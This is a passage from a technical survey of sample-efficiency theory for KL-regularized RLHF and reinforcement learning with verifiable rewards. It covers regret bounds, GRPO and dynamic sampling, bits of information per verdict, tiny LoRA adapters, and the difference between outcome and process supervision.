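To turn the quadratic formula into a guarantee, the learner needs accurate rewards for the responses that its final policy will give. Zhao and colleagues collect the data in two stages. The learner samples m responses from the reference model, fits a reward function to their ratings and computes the best policy for it. It then samples n responses from that policy and fits the reward function again to all the data. Apart from logarithms and the size of the reward class, the numbers needed are of order

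m = D²/β² and n = 1/(βε)

Here D² is a version of the coverage coefficient for rewards instead of probabilities. It is the largest possible ratio of two candidate reward functions' squared difference on a single response to their average squared difference on the reference model's responses. With d features, D² can be as low as about d if the reference model's responses vary in all of them.

The m responses reduce the error to less than β on every response. The probabilities under the new policy are then within a constant factor of those under π*, so data from the new policy also cover the final policy. With D² = 100 and β = 0.1, this stage takes about 10,000 responses, however small ε is. The other stage takes about 1,000 for ε = 0.01 and 10,000 for ε = 0.001. Earlier guarantees multiplied the coverage term by 1/ε², whereas this one adds the numbers of responses needed for the two stages.

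This kind of coverage is a strong assumption because the reference model has to reveal errors about every response, including those the best policy would hardly ever give. If it covers only policies within a certain KL divergence of itself, the bound becomes C/(βε), where C is the coverage coefficient for those policies. For comparisons, both stages also grow by a factor of exp(B), where B is the largest possible reward, because of the lopsided comparisons discussed earlier.

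Zhao and colleagues also proved a lower bound of order min{1/(βε), 1/ε²} for both ratings and comparisons, again ignoring the size of the reward class. The first term is smaller only when ε < β, so the penalty can speed up learning only if the developer wants a shortfall smaller than β.

### Learning without the coverage assumption

Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, removed this assumption by making the learner explore. Their algorithm adds a bonus to the estimated reward of each response, which is larger when the candidate reward functions disagree about it. The policy formula then gives more probability to responses that are either good or uncertain. Regret is of order

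(d/β) · log(|R| · T)

where d is the eluder dimension and |R| the number of candidate reward functions.

The logarithm comes from adding up squared errors. After t observations, a typical estimate has an error of about 1/√t. Adding these errors over 100,000 rounds gives about 630, which is of order √T. Adding their squares, 1/t, gives about 12, which is of order log T.

The bonus also lets the learner average the error over its own policy, which generates its data. The exact version of the quadratic formula averages the error over a policy between the learner's and π*, from which the learner has no data. The learner's own policy can replace that one if the bonus keeps every estimated reward from falling below the true one.

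The result extends to tasks of H steps, but with an extra factor of H². It assumes that the learner receives a numerical reward for each response, as it would from an automatic checker, although Zhao and colleagues expect the result to carry over to comparisons. As practical support, they cite large models that improved a great deal with only tens of thousands of samples or thousands of training steps. But those models also started from extensive pretraining, so their efficiency is weak evidence about the penalty's effect.

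### Greedy sampling

The bonus can be computationally demanding, and for comparisons it turned out to be unnecessary. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analysed a learner that acts on its current estimate without a bonus. In each round it samples one response from its current policy and one from the reference model, and a rater compares them. The learner then fits a reward function to all comparisons so far by maximum likelihood and uses the best policy for that function in the next round.

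In an ordinary bandit problem, such a learner may abandon a good option after a few unlucky results. Under the penalty, no policy that the formula can produce abandons an option. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then for every response

exp(−1/β) ≤ π(y) / π_ref(y) ≤ exp(1/β)

With β = 1, every response keeps at least 37% of its reference probability. Half of the responses that raters read come from the reference model, so the learner also steadily receives varied data. Regret counts only the response from the current policy.

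Wu and colleagues proved that regret grows with log T and that a fixed dataset covering the best policy needs on the order of 1/ε comparisons. Both results hold for the Bradley–Terry model and for preferences without an underlying reward. Without an underlying reward, the target is a penalised version of the von Neumann winner. Ye and colleagues had earlier obtained rates of √T and 1/ε² for this target. In simulations, greedy sampling did about as well as methods with a bonus.

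The bound's weakness is its constant, which grows exponentially with 1/β. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) addresses a different factor, the eluder dimension, for greedy sampling in contextual bandits.

### Other penalties, circular preferences and old data

The usual penalty, reverse KL, averages log(π/π_ref) over the trained model's responses. Forward KL averages log(π_ref/π) over the reference model's responses, so it heavily penalizes the trained model for giving almost no probability to a response the reference model produces. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, proved logarithmic regret for a broad family of penalties that includes both. The family excludes total variation and pure chi-squared divergence, under which the best policy can give some responses a probability of zero.

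Their bound contains a constant that depends on the penalty. By their definition, it works out to 1 for reverse KL and less than 1 for a mixture of KL and chi-squared. For forward KL, it is the largest ratio between a response's probability under the policies considered and its probability under the reference model, so the bound again depends on the coverage coefficient. Since the algorithm learns from Bradley–Terry comparisons, the result for reverse KL also gives a logarithmic bound for comparisons that grows only in proportion to 1/β, which the 2025 analysis left open.

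For fixed datasets, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability*, obtained the 1/ε rate under forward KL. The data have to cover only one policy, and the rate returns to 1/ε² when the penalty is weak. Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, found the same pattern for reverse KL. They consider S prompts with K unrelated responses each, and a pessimistic learner that deducts its uncertainty from each estimated reward. After n observations its shortfall is of order

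min{ SKC/(βn), √(SKC/n) }

where C is the coverage coefficient of the best policy. Lower bounds match both expressions up to logarithms. With one prompt, the four responses from the running example and β = 0.1, C is 3.9 and the faster rate takes over after about 1,600 observations.

Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, studied preferences that can go in circles. They showed that the shortfall is quadratic in the estimation error for every strongly convex penalty, meaning one whose curvature never falls below a fixed level. The effect therefore doesn't depend on the explicit formula for π*. If the available responses vary all d features sufficiently, greedy sampling has a regret of order

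min{ (d⁴/β) · log² T, d² · √T }

apart from a factor for how well the responses vary the features. The slower-growing expression is not necessarily the smaller one. With d = 10 and β = 1, it takes about 2 billion rounds before the logarithmic bound is better than the √T bound, ignoring constants.

### The factor K remains

Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, give the clearest comparison with the classical theory because they study K unrelated options. In each round, their algorithm works as follows:

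1. It computes the average observed reward of each option.
2. It adds a bonus proportional to √(log(TK/δ)/N), where N is the number of times it has chosen the option and δ the permitted chance of failure, and limits the result to between 0 and 1.
3. It puts these optimistic rewards into the formula for the best policy and samples an option.

If the penalty strength β is at least √(K/T), regret is of order (K/β) · log² T, or ηK · log² T in the paper's notation, where η = 1/β. If the penalty is weaker, regret is of order √(KT) up to logarithmic factors, as in an ordinary bandit problem. For K = 1,000 and T = 100,000, the boundary is β = 0.1.

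The factor K · log T comes from adding up the squared errors of the K options. An option's squared error is about 1/N after it has been chosen N times, so its contributions add up to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, or about log N. The other factor of log T comes from the bonus, which has to be large enough to hold in every round at once.

Ji and colleagues also proved a lower bound of order (K/β) · log(β²T/K) for the stronger penalties. In their proof, half of the options have slightly different rewards from the rest, some higher and some lower. Each error causes only a small loss, but a learner who sees one reward per round makes errors on a fixed share of all K options, and the losses add up. The classical example of one slightly better coin among 1,000 doesn't prove the bound, because a strongly penalised policy has to stay close to the reference model. It would choose the better coin only about one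 time in 1,000 even if it knew which one it was, so missing that coin causes little loss.

The table compares the bounds for K = 1,000 and β = 1, without constants.

| Rounds T | Lower bound with penalty: K · log(T/K) | Upper bound with penalty: K · log² T | Ordinary bandit rate: √(KT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 4,600 | 133,000 | 10,000 |
| 10 million | 9,200 | 260,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 billion | 13,800 | 429,000 | 1 million |
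| 100 billion | 18,400 | 642,000 | 10 million |

The logarithmic guarantee becomes better than √(KT) only at around 100 million rounds. The actual regret may improve much earlier, since the extra logarithm in the upper bound may come from the proof, as Ji and colleagues suspect. In simulations with four options and a million rounds, regret without a penalty grew like √T. With a penalty, the growth slowed over time, and it slowed sooner for larger β.

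No published theorem seems to give the matching rate under full information, but the quadratic formula suggests one when rewards come from fixed distributions. If a single reward has variance 1, each option's average has variance 1/t after t rounds. The shortfall is then at most about 1/(2βt), which adds up to roughly log T/(2β) over T rounds. For T = 100,000 and β = 1, this total is about 6 for any number of options K, whereas the lower bound for bandit feedback with 1,000 options is of order 4,600.

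If this calculation is right, the penalty speeds up learning in both regimes, but with or without it, bandit feedback multiplies the number of rounds needed for an average loss of ε by about K. With the penalty, that number rises from 1/(βε) under full information to K/(βε) under bandit feedback.

When K, the number of possible responses, is 10^470, no realistic β exceeds √(K/T), so regret returns to √(KT). A useful bound must again replace K with the number of features or a similar measure.

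### The penalised optimum is not the best response

All these rates compare the learner with π*, which by design gives worse responses some of the time. In the example with two responses, it gives the worse one 27% of the time. Over 100,000 rounds, a learner that follows π* loses about 27,000 compared with always giving the better response, while its penalised regret may be as low as 6. Ji and colleagues therefore warn that an algorithm with logarithmic penalised regret may not have the best possible ordinary regret.

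Reducing β brings π* closer to the best response. If the reference model gives the best response with probability p, always giving that response incurs a penalty of β · log(1/p). Since π* has the highest penalised value, its average reward is at most this far below the best response's reward. For p = 1 in a million, log(1/p) is 13.8, so guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.01 this way requires β ≈ 0.0007. More generally, β has to shrink in proportion to ε, so 1/(βε) becomes 13.8/ε² and the faster rate is lost.

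So whether the gain is real depends on what the penalty is for. Training on human preferences can weaken abilities that the model acquired earlier, which developers call the alignment tax. If the reward doesn't measure those abilities, staying near the reference model is part of the goal, and reaching π* with fewer judgements is a real gain. If the penalty is only meant to limit the damage from errors in the reward model, the developer's goal is still to maximise the true reward, and the worst-case rate for that remains 1/ε².

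### Weak penalties, wrong reward models and no penalty at all

Greedy sampling has the worst constant, which includes the factor exp(1/β). This factor is 2.7 for β = 1, about 22,000 for β = 0.1 and 3 × 10^43 for β = 0.01, so the guarantee is of little use when the penalty is weak. The logarithmic rate does not depend on this factor. The bounds for the methods that add a bonus, and for the pessimistic method for fixed datasets, grow only in proportion to 1/β, but these methods require estimates of uncertainty, which are difficult to obtain for a large network.

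When the reward class does not contain the true reward, the quadratic formula still limits the shortfall caused by the remaining error. If every estimated reward is within 0.1 of the true reward, the shortfall is at most 0.1²/(2β), or 0.005 for β = 1. A weaker penalty of β = 0.1 raises the limit to 0.05.

Some recipes from 2025 and 2026 for training reasoning models omit the penalty. With β = 0, none of the faster rates in this section applies. Stopping early or taking small steps may keep the model near its starting point, but neither changes the objective, so the loss does not become quadratic in the reward error. The K/ε rate for realizable classification, where some hypothesis answers every question correctly, still holds because it does not depend on the penalty.

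## How much does reinforcement learning learn from each sampled response?

A verdict of "right" or "wrong" carries at most one bit of information, however long the response is. If the model succeeds 1% of the time, each verdict carries about 0.08 bits on average. Next-token prediction supplies one to three bits per token, so by this count reinforcement learning is thousands of times less efficient. Yet some models have improved a great deal on a few hundred thousand verdicts or fewer, because most of the bits in a text have nothing to do with the task.

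How much an algorithm learns from each response also depends on the source of the reward. Scores from a reward model add no information about human preferences beyond the data the developer already has, so an algorithm that receives only a few scores is limited by computation. A reward from an automatic checker or a live rater can add new information.

### The exact gradient and its estimate

For a single prompt, and leaving out the KL penalty, the value of a policy is V = Σ π(y) · r(y). The change to the network's weights that raises V fastest is the gradient

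∇V = Σ π(y) · r(y) · ∇log π(y)

where the sum runs over all possible responses. The vector ∇log π(y) is the direction that makes response y more probable. The exact gradient adds up these directions, weighting each by the response's probability and reward.

Nobody can compute a sum over 10^470 responses. The algorithm instead samples one response y from the policy and uses

r(y) · ∇log π(y)

This estimate is correct on average because the policy samples each response with probability equal to its weight in the sum. Like EXP3, the estimate divides by the probability of the choice, since ∇log π(y) = ∇π(y)/π(y).

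In the example with four equally likely responses, suppose the policy has one adjustable score per response and each response's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score. The table shows how each method would change the scores.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Exact gradient | +0.14 | +0.04 | −0.06 | −0.11 |
| Estimate after sampling C | −0.05 | −0.05 | +0.15 | −0.05 |
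| Same estimate with a baseline of 0.45 | +0.06 | +0.06 | −0.19 | +0.06 |

With full information, one round is enough to compute the exact gradient, which raises A the most. The sampled estimate raises C, a poor response, only because C's reward is positive.

A baseline corrects this. The algorithm subtracts a constant b from the reward and uses (r(y) − b) · ∇log π(y), where r(y) − b is the advantage of the response. Because the probabilities always add up to 1, the terms with b cancel on average, so the average of the estimate stays the same. With b = 0.45, the policy's average reward, sampling C now lowers C. But it raises A and D by the same amount, since C's reward doesn't show which of them is better.

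In this example, the baseline cuts the variance of the estimate to about a third, so averaging 200 samples, rather than about 610, brings the typical error down to a tenth of the gradient's length.

The gradient is much harder to estimate when the rewarded response is rare. If one response has a probability of 0.001 and a reward of 1, and all others have a reward of 0, the exact gradient for that response's score is about 0.001. The one-sample estimate without a baseline is 0 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and about 1 in the remaining case, so reducing the typical error to 10% of the gradient takes an average over around 100,000 samples.

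The exact gradient also gives this response a weight of just 0.001, so missing information is only part of the problem. With steps of size 1, the exact gradient takes about 1,000 steps to raise the response's probability from 0.1% to 50%. Hedge, with full information and a learning rate of 1, takes seven rounds, because its update is equally strong however rare the better option is. If every reward were known, there would therefore be little reason to use the policy gradient. These numbers assume that each response has its own score. In a neural network, responses share parameters, so learning from one also changes the scores of the others.

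### Group-relative advantages

PPO gets its baseline from a value model, a second network about as large as the policy that predicts the reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which does without this network. The policy generates a group of G responses to the same prompt, and the advantage of response i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − the group's mean reward) / (the standard deviation of the group's rewards)

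Every token of the response receives the same advantage, although some variants reward individual steps. According to Lambert, GRPO saves memory because training holds two copies of the model instead of three. But it usually needs more responses per prompt.

DeepSeekMath's training sampled 64 responses to each of about 144,000 mathematics questions and scored them with a learned reward model. Accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 46.8% to 51.7%. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) also describes using this method to align a general model with human preferences.

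The group mean includes the response's own reward. If the algorithm subtracted only the mean, this would multiply the average estimate by 1 − 1/G, or 7/8 for groups of eight, without changing its direction. Dividing by the standard deviation has a larger effect. If one response in eight is correct, it gets an advantage of 2.65 and the seven wrong ones get −0.38 each. If four are correct, each correct response gets +1 and each wrong one gets −1.

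The division also removes the scale of the rewards. Scores of 0.50 and 0.51 lead to the same advantages as scores of 0 and 1, so when responses are almost equally good, small errors in the reward model's scores can cause full-sized updates. A response also gets a positive advantage whenever its reward is above its group's average. In a group of only C and D, C has an advantage of +1, although its reward is below the policy's average.

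### When all rewards in a group are equal

If all eight responses are wrong, or all eight are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from their rewards. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out that only the KL penalty can still change the weights in this case.

If a model samples a good response with probability 0.001, a group of eight responses contains it with probability 1 − 0.999⁸, or about 0.8%. Out of 1,000 groups, about eight contain it. With a right-or-wrong reward, the other 992 groups, with nearly 8,000 responses, provide no gradient. A reward model would give those responses different scores, but the updates would only favour some mediocre responses over others. Groups of 64 would contain the good response 6.2% of the time, but each group would require eight times as many samples.

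| Success probability p | Groups of eight with both a success and a failure | Average number of responses until both appear | Average information per verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | 3 | 1 bit |
| 0.1 | 57% | 10 | 0.47 bits |
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 100 | 0.08 bits |
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 1,000 | 0.011 bits |

The formula in the third column, 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1, comes from *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025). All the numbers are the same for p and 1 − p, so questions that a model answers correctly 99% of the time are as uninformative as those it gets wrong 99% of the time.

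One remedy is dynamic sampling, which discards groups whose responses all receive the same reward and keeps sampling until the batch is full. *DAPO* (2025) tested it on a model with 32 billion parameters, using groups of 16 responses. Adding it after four other changes raised the score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high-school students, from 42 to 50. But generating the discarded responses still takes computing time. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* notes that reported training steps don't include this sampling, and that there can be five times as many sampling steps as training steps.

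The benefit is also less certain than the DAPO result suggests. In experiments with groups of eight responses, *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that dynamic sampling required more computation and hindered further improvement after about 75 steps. The paper's explanation is that filtering may remove all the correct responses to a prompt and leave only inferior ones. This explanation does not apply to DAPO's filter, which removes whole groups.

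*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) raises another objection. On hard prompts, dynamic sampling multiplies the average advantage of wrong responses by much more than that of right ones. For p = 0.001 and groups of eight, the factors are about 143 for wrong responses and 1 for right ones. However, right responses become about 125 times as common in the batch, and the advantages in each group still sum to zero. The asymmetry alone therefore doesn't show that training neglects the right responses.

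Other methods try to avoid the wasted samples. *Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* (2025) proposes sampling in stages and stopping once a correct response appears. If none appears, the algorithm reuses an earlier correct response to the same prompt, if there is one.

Even after the algorithm finds a rare response, it learns from that response only gradually. PPO and GRPO limit, or "clip", how far an update can usefully change a token's probability before the next round of sampling. With the usual limit of 20%, as *DAPO* illustrates, a probability of 0.01 can rise to only 0.012 in one round. At that rate it takes 22 rounds to reach 0.5, and the token has to appear in successful responses in every round. DAPO raises the upper limit to 28%, which reduces this to 16 rounds.

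### Counting bits

The last column of the table is the entropy of the verdict,

H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

For p = 0.01, a success provides 6.6 bits but happens only once in 100 attempts on average. A failure provides 0.014 bits, because the model was almost certain to fail. The average is about 0.08 bits per attempt.

Suppose a question has 1,000 possible answers, each equally likely to be the right one. A learner who sees the right answer gains about 10 bits, while one who learns only whether a single guess was right gains 0.011 bits on average. The ratio is about 870, close to the factor of K = 1,000 by which bandit feedback can slow learning in realizable classification.

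Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (September 2025) extends the count of information from verdicts to weight updates. A policy-gradient update is the advantage multiplied by ∇log π(y). Once the algorithm has sampled a response, the second factor depends only on the model and the response, so only the advantage can carry information about the reward function. By the data-processing inequality, further processing cannot add to that information, so an update based on one response carries at most the entropy of the advantage, regardless of the network's size.

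The limit may apply only to policy-gradient methods. Thinking Machines Lab suggests that an algorithm could learn more from each episode (one complete attempt at a task) if it also learned to predict what it observes.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) compares this limit with pretraining. A token can provide at most about 16 bits early in pretraining and perhaps 3 bits later. In reinforcement learning, a reasoning model may write 10,000 tokens before it receives one bit, and an agent working on a long task may write a million. The essay estimates that reinforcement learning provides 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training than pretraining. Low success rates reduce the information per token further. At p = 0.01 and 10,000 tokens per attempt, a model must generate about 124,000 tokens for each bit.

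These figures are upper limits, as stated in the essay, so a model may learn less from either kind of training. Graded rewards could raise the limit for reinforcement learning, since a 32-bit score could in theory carry 32 bits. According to the essay, though, a model probably couldn't use more than a few of them.

### How small an update can be

If reinforcement learning supplies so little information, a few adjustable weights should be enough to store it. Thinking Machines Lab tested this prediction with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and adds to each weight matrix the product of two much smaller matrices. The rank sets the size of these smaller matrices, and at rank 1 each is a single row or column of numbers.

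The team trained Llama-3.1-8B with a simple policy-gradient method on MATH and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. With the learning rate tuned for each case, rank-1 LoRA adapters reached the same accuracy as training all the weights. The MATH run used about 10,000 problems with 32 responses each, so the rewards contained at most about 320,000 bits, while the rank-1 adapter has 3 million parameters. A larger experiment with Qwen3-8B on harder problems gave similar results. *Tina* also reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with LoRA was competitive with other reinforcement-learning models built on the same base.

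In supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, Thinking Machines Lab found that low-rank adapters fell behind once the dataset exceeded their capacity. This difference fits the count, but it could also have arisen because the mathematics tasks required only a small change to the model.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) made the adapters far smaller in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. Their method combines fixed random matrices with directions taken from the model's own weights and trains only a few numbers that control the mixture. With GRPO on GSM8K, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model had the following accuracies.

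| Trained parameters | Reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

The 13 parameters take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits. Training covered 7,500 problems three times with four responses each, so the algorithm received 90,000 rewards. Even if each reward had carried a full bit, the parameters could have stored at most 208 of those bits, about one for every 430 rewards. The ceiling of one bit per response therefore did not limit this run. Supervised fine-tuning had the same 208 bits of storage and used them less effectively.

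Some of the improvement on GSM8K may come from the test conditions. In another set of results, Morris and colleagues cite an earlier study's figure of 88.2% accuracy for the same untrained model. From that baseline, the gain with 13 parameters is less than 4 points. Accuracy also improved on harder material. Across six mathematics tests, the average rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 parameters, 53.2% with 196 and 55.2% with all the weights.

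The result also depends on the model. Llama barely improved with fewer than five parameters and reached 85% on GSM8K with 500. Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen may have seen similar problems during pretraining. The supervised fine-tuning runs in their comparison used existing solutions, and training on the model's own responses might give different results. All the experiments involve mathematics.

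### Useful and useless bits

A worked solution of 500 tokens may contain 500 bits at one bit per token, but most of them concern wording, notation and the order of the steps. Morris and colleagues argue that supervised fine-tuning cannot distinguish these details from the parts that make the solution correct, so the model has to store both. In reinforcement learning, the reward separates them. If responses that include an arithmetic check are correct more often, updates that favour checking accumulate over many samples, while changes in wording unrelated to correctness tend to cancel out.

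Counting the bits in a text can mislead, as when a model is trained on its own correct responses. The supervised update for a correct response y follows ∇log π(y), and wrong responses are not used. A policy gradient with a reward of 1 for correct responses, 0 for wrong ones and no baseline gives exactly the same update. *DeepSeekMath* likewise writes supervised and reinforcement methods in one form, in which they differ in the source of the text and the weight of each response. A 1,000-token response might count as 1,000 bits in the supervised description and as at most one bit in the reinforcement description. Because the model wrote the text itself, the only new information is whether the response is correct.

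A demonstration written by a person contains new text and can show a method that the model would hardly ever produce. When a task requires such a method, the verdict on a sampled response provides almost no information, and demonstrations have as large an advantage as the bit count suggests.

If the count is right, the most plausible reason reinforcement learning works so well is that pretraining has already supplied nearly all the necessary information. Choosing one of a million behaviours that a model can already produce takes only about 20 bits. Morris and colleagues suggest that their models already had the knowledge to solve the problems, and that training mainly had to change their style, for instance by making solutions longer. A randomly initialised network would also have to learn language and facts from its rewards, and would hardly ever succeed at first.

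The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay hypothesizes instead that reinforcement learning teaches narrow skills in depth, and that the shortage of information results in a lack of breadth. If so, models should improve more on the tasks they were trained on than on others. The essay does not test this. The 13-parameter results don't settle it either, because both training and testing were in mathematics.

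### Cheap queries and informative queries

The bit count does not distinguish between a reward model's score and a person's judgement, although they differ in price and in the information they add.

| Source of the reward | Cost of one query | New information |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | One pass through a network | None about human preferences |
| Answer key or test program | One automatic check | At most one bit, up to the total that the key or tests contain |
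| Live rater choosing between two responses | A person's reading time | At most one bit about human preferences |

InstructGPT's roughly 33,000 rankings could have contained at most about 610,000 bits in total, even if each had covered nine responses. Scoring billions of responses with the reward model does not increase that total.

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) use the data-processing inequality to argue that sampling from the policy adds no information about human preferences when a reward model fitted to old comparisons supplies the labels. In theory, one could compute the best policy for that reward model without sampling. Bandit feedback therefore increases the computation the developer needs. Full information about the learned reward would avoid that extra computation but would not correct any of the reward model's errors.

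Swamy and colleagues also prove that DPO leads to the same policy as fitting a reward model first if optimisation is perfect and the reward model and policy can represent the same reward functions. In their experiments on summarising online posts, however, policies that learned from samples ranked by a reward model had win rates 10 to 12 percentage points higher than policies trained without one, with GPT-4o as the judge. Both methods used the same comparisons, optimiser and number of training steps.

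The extra samples don't appear to explain this result, so it doesn't necessarily contradict the information argument. When Swamy and colleagues added new prompts and nearly tripled the number of sampled training pairs, the win rate barely changed. Like Shi and colleagues, they suspect that the reward is simpler to learn than the best policy for it. Consistent with this, the advantage shrank to about one point for two-word summaries. It disappeared when the reward was the word overlap with a reference summary, which is about as complicated as the policy that maximises it.

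With an automatic checker, rewards can contain information that no human comparison does. But repeated checks of the same question cannot reveal more than its answer. DAPO's training data contain 17,000 problems with whole-number answers. If every answer were a number below 1,000, the answer key would contain at most about 170,000 bits. A single pass with 16 responses per problem produces 272,000 verdicts, so the answer key already sets a tighter limit than one bit per verdict.

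The developer has the answer key and could show it to the model, giving it full information about the final answers. The model might then memorise 17,000 numbers without learning how to derive them. The key doesn't contain the derivations, so the algorithm has to generate them and check the answers they produce. Much of what this search requires is computation.

When live raters judge responses, the developer has no answer key to consult instead. By judging a new kind of response, raters can reveal an error in the reward model that no amount of sampling against that model would expose, so more computing power cannot replace their judgements.

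## What is lost when only the whole response is judged?

A single judgment of a long response doesn't show which parts were good or bad. If the total reward is a sum over steps and the data cover each kind of step well, a learner that sees only the total needs only about H times as many responses as one that sees a reward for every step, where H is the number of steps. If a single wrong step spoils the result, the number of responses needed can double with every additional step.

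In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) distinguish outcome supervision, which gives one reward for the complete response, from process supervision, which gives a reward for each step. Human comparisons of complete responses and automatic checks of final answers are both outcome supervision.

### One wrong step out of five

Suppose a train travels at 60 km/h for two hours and then at 80 km/h for three hours. A model has to find its average speed and makes one mistake.

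| Step | The model writes | Outcome supervision | Process supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 × 2 = 120 km | | right |
| 2 | 80 × 3 = 210 km | | wrong |
| 3 | 120 + 210 = 330 km | | right, given step 2 |
| 4 | 2 + 3 = 5 hours | | right |
| 5 | 330 / 5 = 66 km/h | wrong | right, given step 3 |

The outcome label shows only that 66 is wrong (the correct answer is 72). Working out which steps caused the error is the credit-assignment problem. Basic GRPO gives every token of this response the same negative advantage, so the update also makes the correct steps 1 and 4 less likely.

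These errors tend to average out over many responses. Suppose the model gets each of the five steps right 90% of the time, and the answer is right only if all five steps are. Responses with a correct first step succeed 66% of the time, while those with a wrong first step never do. On average, the updates favour the correct step, even though a third of the responses that contain it fail and so count against it.

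Longer responses require averaging over more samples to find which step was a mistake. If a response has 100 steps, each independently right 99% of the time, and one wrong step makes it fail, 37% of responses succeed. The first step is wrong in about ten of every 1,000 responses. All ten fail, but so do 63% of the others, so it takes about 1,000 responses to distinguish the effect of that mistake from failures caused by other steps. A label on each step identifies the mistake the first time it occurs.

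### When the total is a sum over steps

Jia and colleagues proved that outcome supervision need not be much harder when the total is a sum of step rewards. Their learner has a fixed dataset of n responses and their totals. It looks for step rewards whose sums match the totals as closely as possible (least squares) and then uses them as if they were process labels. For any policy, the error in its estimated value is at most of order

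H^(3/2) · √(C · log(|R|/δ) / n)

where the total reward lies between 0 and 1 and |R| is the number of candidate reward functions. C is a coverage coefficient for single steps. It compares how often the policy and the data reach a given state and take a given step there, and is the largest such ratio.

A coefficient for complete responses would be far larger. If a response has 20 steps with two options each, and the options in the data were chosen uniformly at random, then a policy that always picks the same options has a ratio of 2 at each step (its probability of 1 divided by the data's 1/2). The ratio for the complete response is 2^20, or about a million.

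The difficulty in the proof is that errors can cancel. An estimate that is 0.3 too high for one step and 0.3 too low for another gives the correct total, but a new policy might combine the steps differently. Suppose two beginnings lead to the same state, from which two endings are possible, and the data contain all four combinations. If the estimate is 0.3 too high for one beginning and 0.3 too low for the other, no single error in an ending can cancel both. Some totals would then be wrong, and the errors would show up in the regression.

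An error can remain hidden only if it is the same for both beginnings and both endings have the opposite error. Such errors are harmless because every response through that state contains one beginning and one ending, so the errors cancel. Jia and colleagues apply this argument to every state that appears often in the data. The new policy can reach the other states at most C times as often as they appear in the data, so their contribution is small too.

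A similar bound holds for comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model, with an additional factor that grows exponentially with the range of the total reward.

Offline learning can need more data when only outcomes are labeled. In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) consider responses of H steps, with each step's reward between 0 and 1, so the total can be as high as H. To come within ε of the best policy, a learner needs on the order of H⁴/ε² responses with outcome labels. The corresponding lower bound for step rewards is H³/ε². With ten steps and an ε of 0.5 (5% of the maximum total reward), these rates are 40,000 and 4,000, leaving out constants and coverage.

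A short calculation gives the same rate. A label between 0 and H can have a standard deviation of about H/2, so n labels determine the reward of one step only to within about H/√n. Over H steps, these errors can add up to H²/√n, which falls to ε when n is about H⁴/ε². If the label were instead the sum of H independent step rewards, each with its own noise, its standard deviation would be about √H and the same calculation would give H³/ε², so part of the extra data requirement comes from how noisy the label may be.

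### When one wrong step spoils the result

A sum of step rewards poorly describes many mathematical solutions, since four correct steps out of five can still produce a wrong answer. Ren and Xie also consider a reward of 1 if every step is right and 0 otherwise. With this reward, a learner with a fixed dataset may need on the order of 2^H responses, even if the coverage coefficient for single steps is at most 2.

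With 20 steps and two options at each, a random response is correct at every step about once in a million attempts. Until the dataset contains such a response, every label marks a failure and provides almost no information. The table shows how different kinds of feedback would help a learner that could also try new combinations.

| Feedback on each attempt | Attempts up to the first correct one |
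|---|---|
| Right or wrong overall | about 524,000 on average |
| The number of right steps | at most 21 |
| The first wrong step | about 11 on average |
| Every step marked right or wrong | at most 2 |

The second row is still outcome supervision, because the learner receives a single number. But the learner can change one step at a time and see whether the number rises. The exponential scaling in the first row comes from how the outcome combines the steps.

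Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, derives another exponential limit from the way later steps blur the effect of earlier ones. A good and a bad step lead to different distributions over what the response has established so far, and Δ² measures the difference (as a χ² divergence). If at most a fraction η of this difference survives each further step, a learner who sees only final results needs at least on the order of

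1 / (η^k · Δ²)

of them to tell the two apart, where k is the number of steps that follow. For Δ² = 0.1 and η = 0.9, a million results are enough for steps up to about 110 steps before the end. With η = 0.7, they are enough for only about 32.

Under the current policy, the steps beyond this limit hardly affect the result. At the limit for a million results, replacing the bad step with the good one changes the success rate by at most 0.05 percentage points. Such a step can still become important as the policy improves. If each of 100 steps is right 90% of the time, a wrong first step lowers the success rate only from 0.003% to zero, but once the other steps are reliable, the first step largely determines whether the response succeeds.

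Emadi confirmed the decay on artificial chains that satisfy the theorem's assumptions, which tests the mathematics but not language models. In a small test of the difference between summed and all-or-nothing rewards, 16% of a language model's 50 solutions to GSM8K problems had at least 80% of their steps right but a wrong final answer.

### The assumption that separates the results

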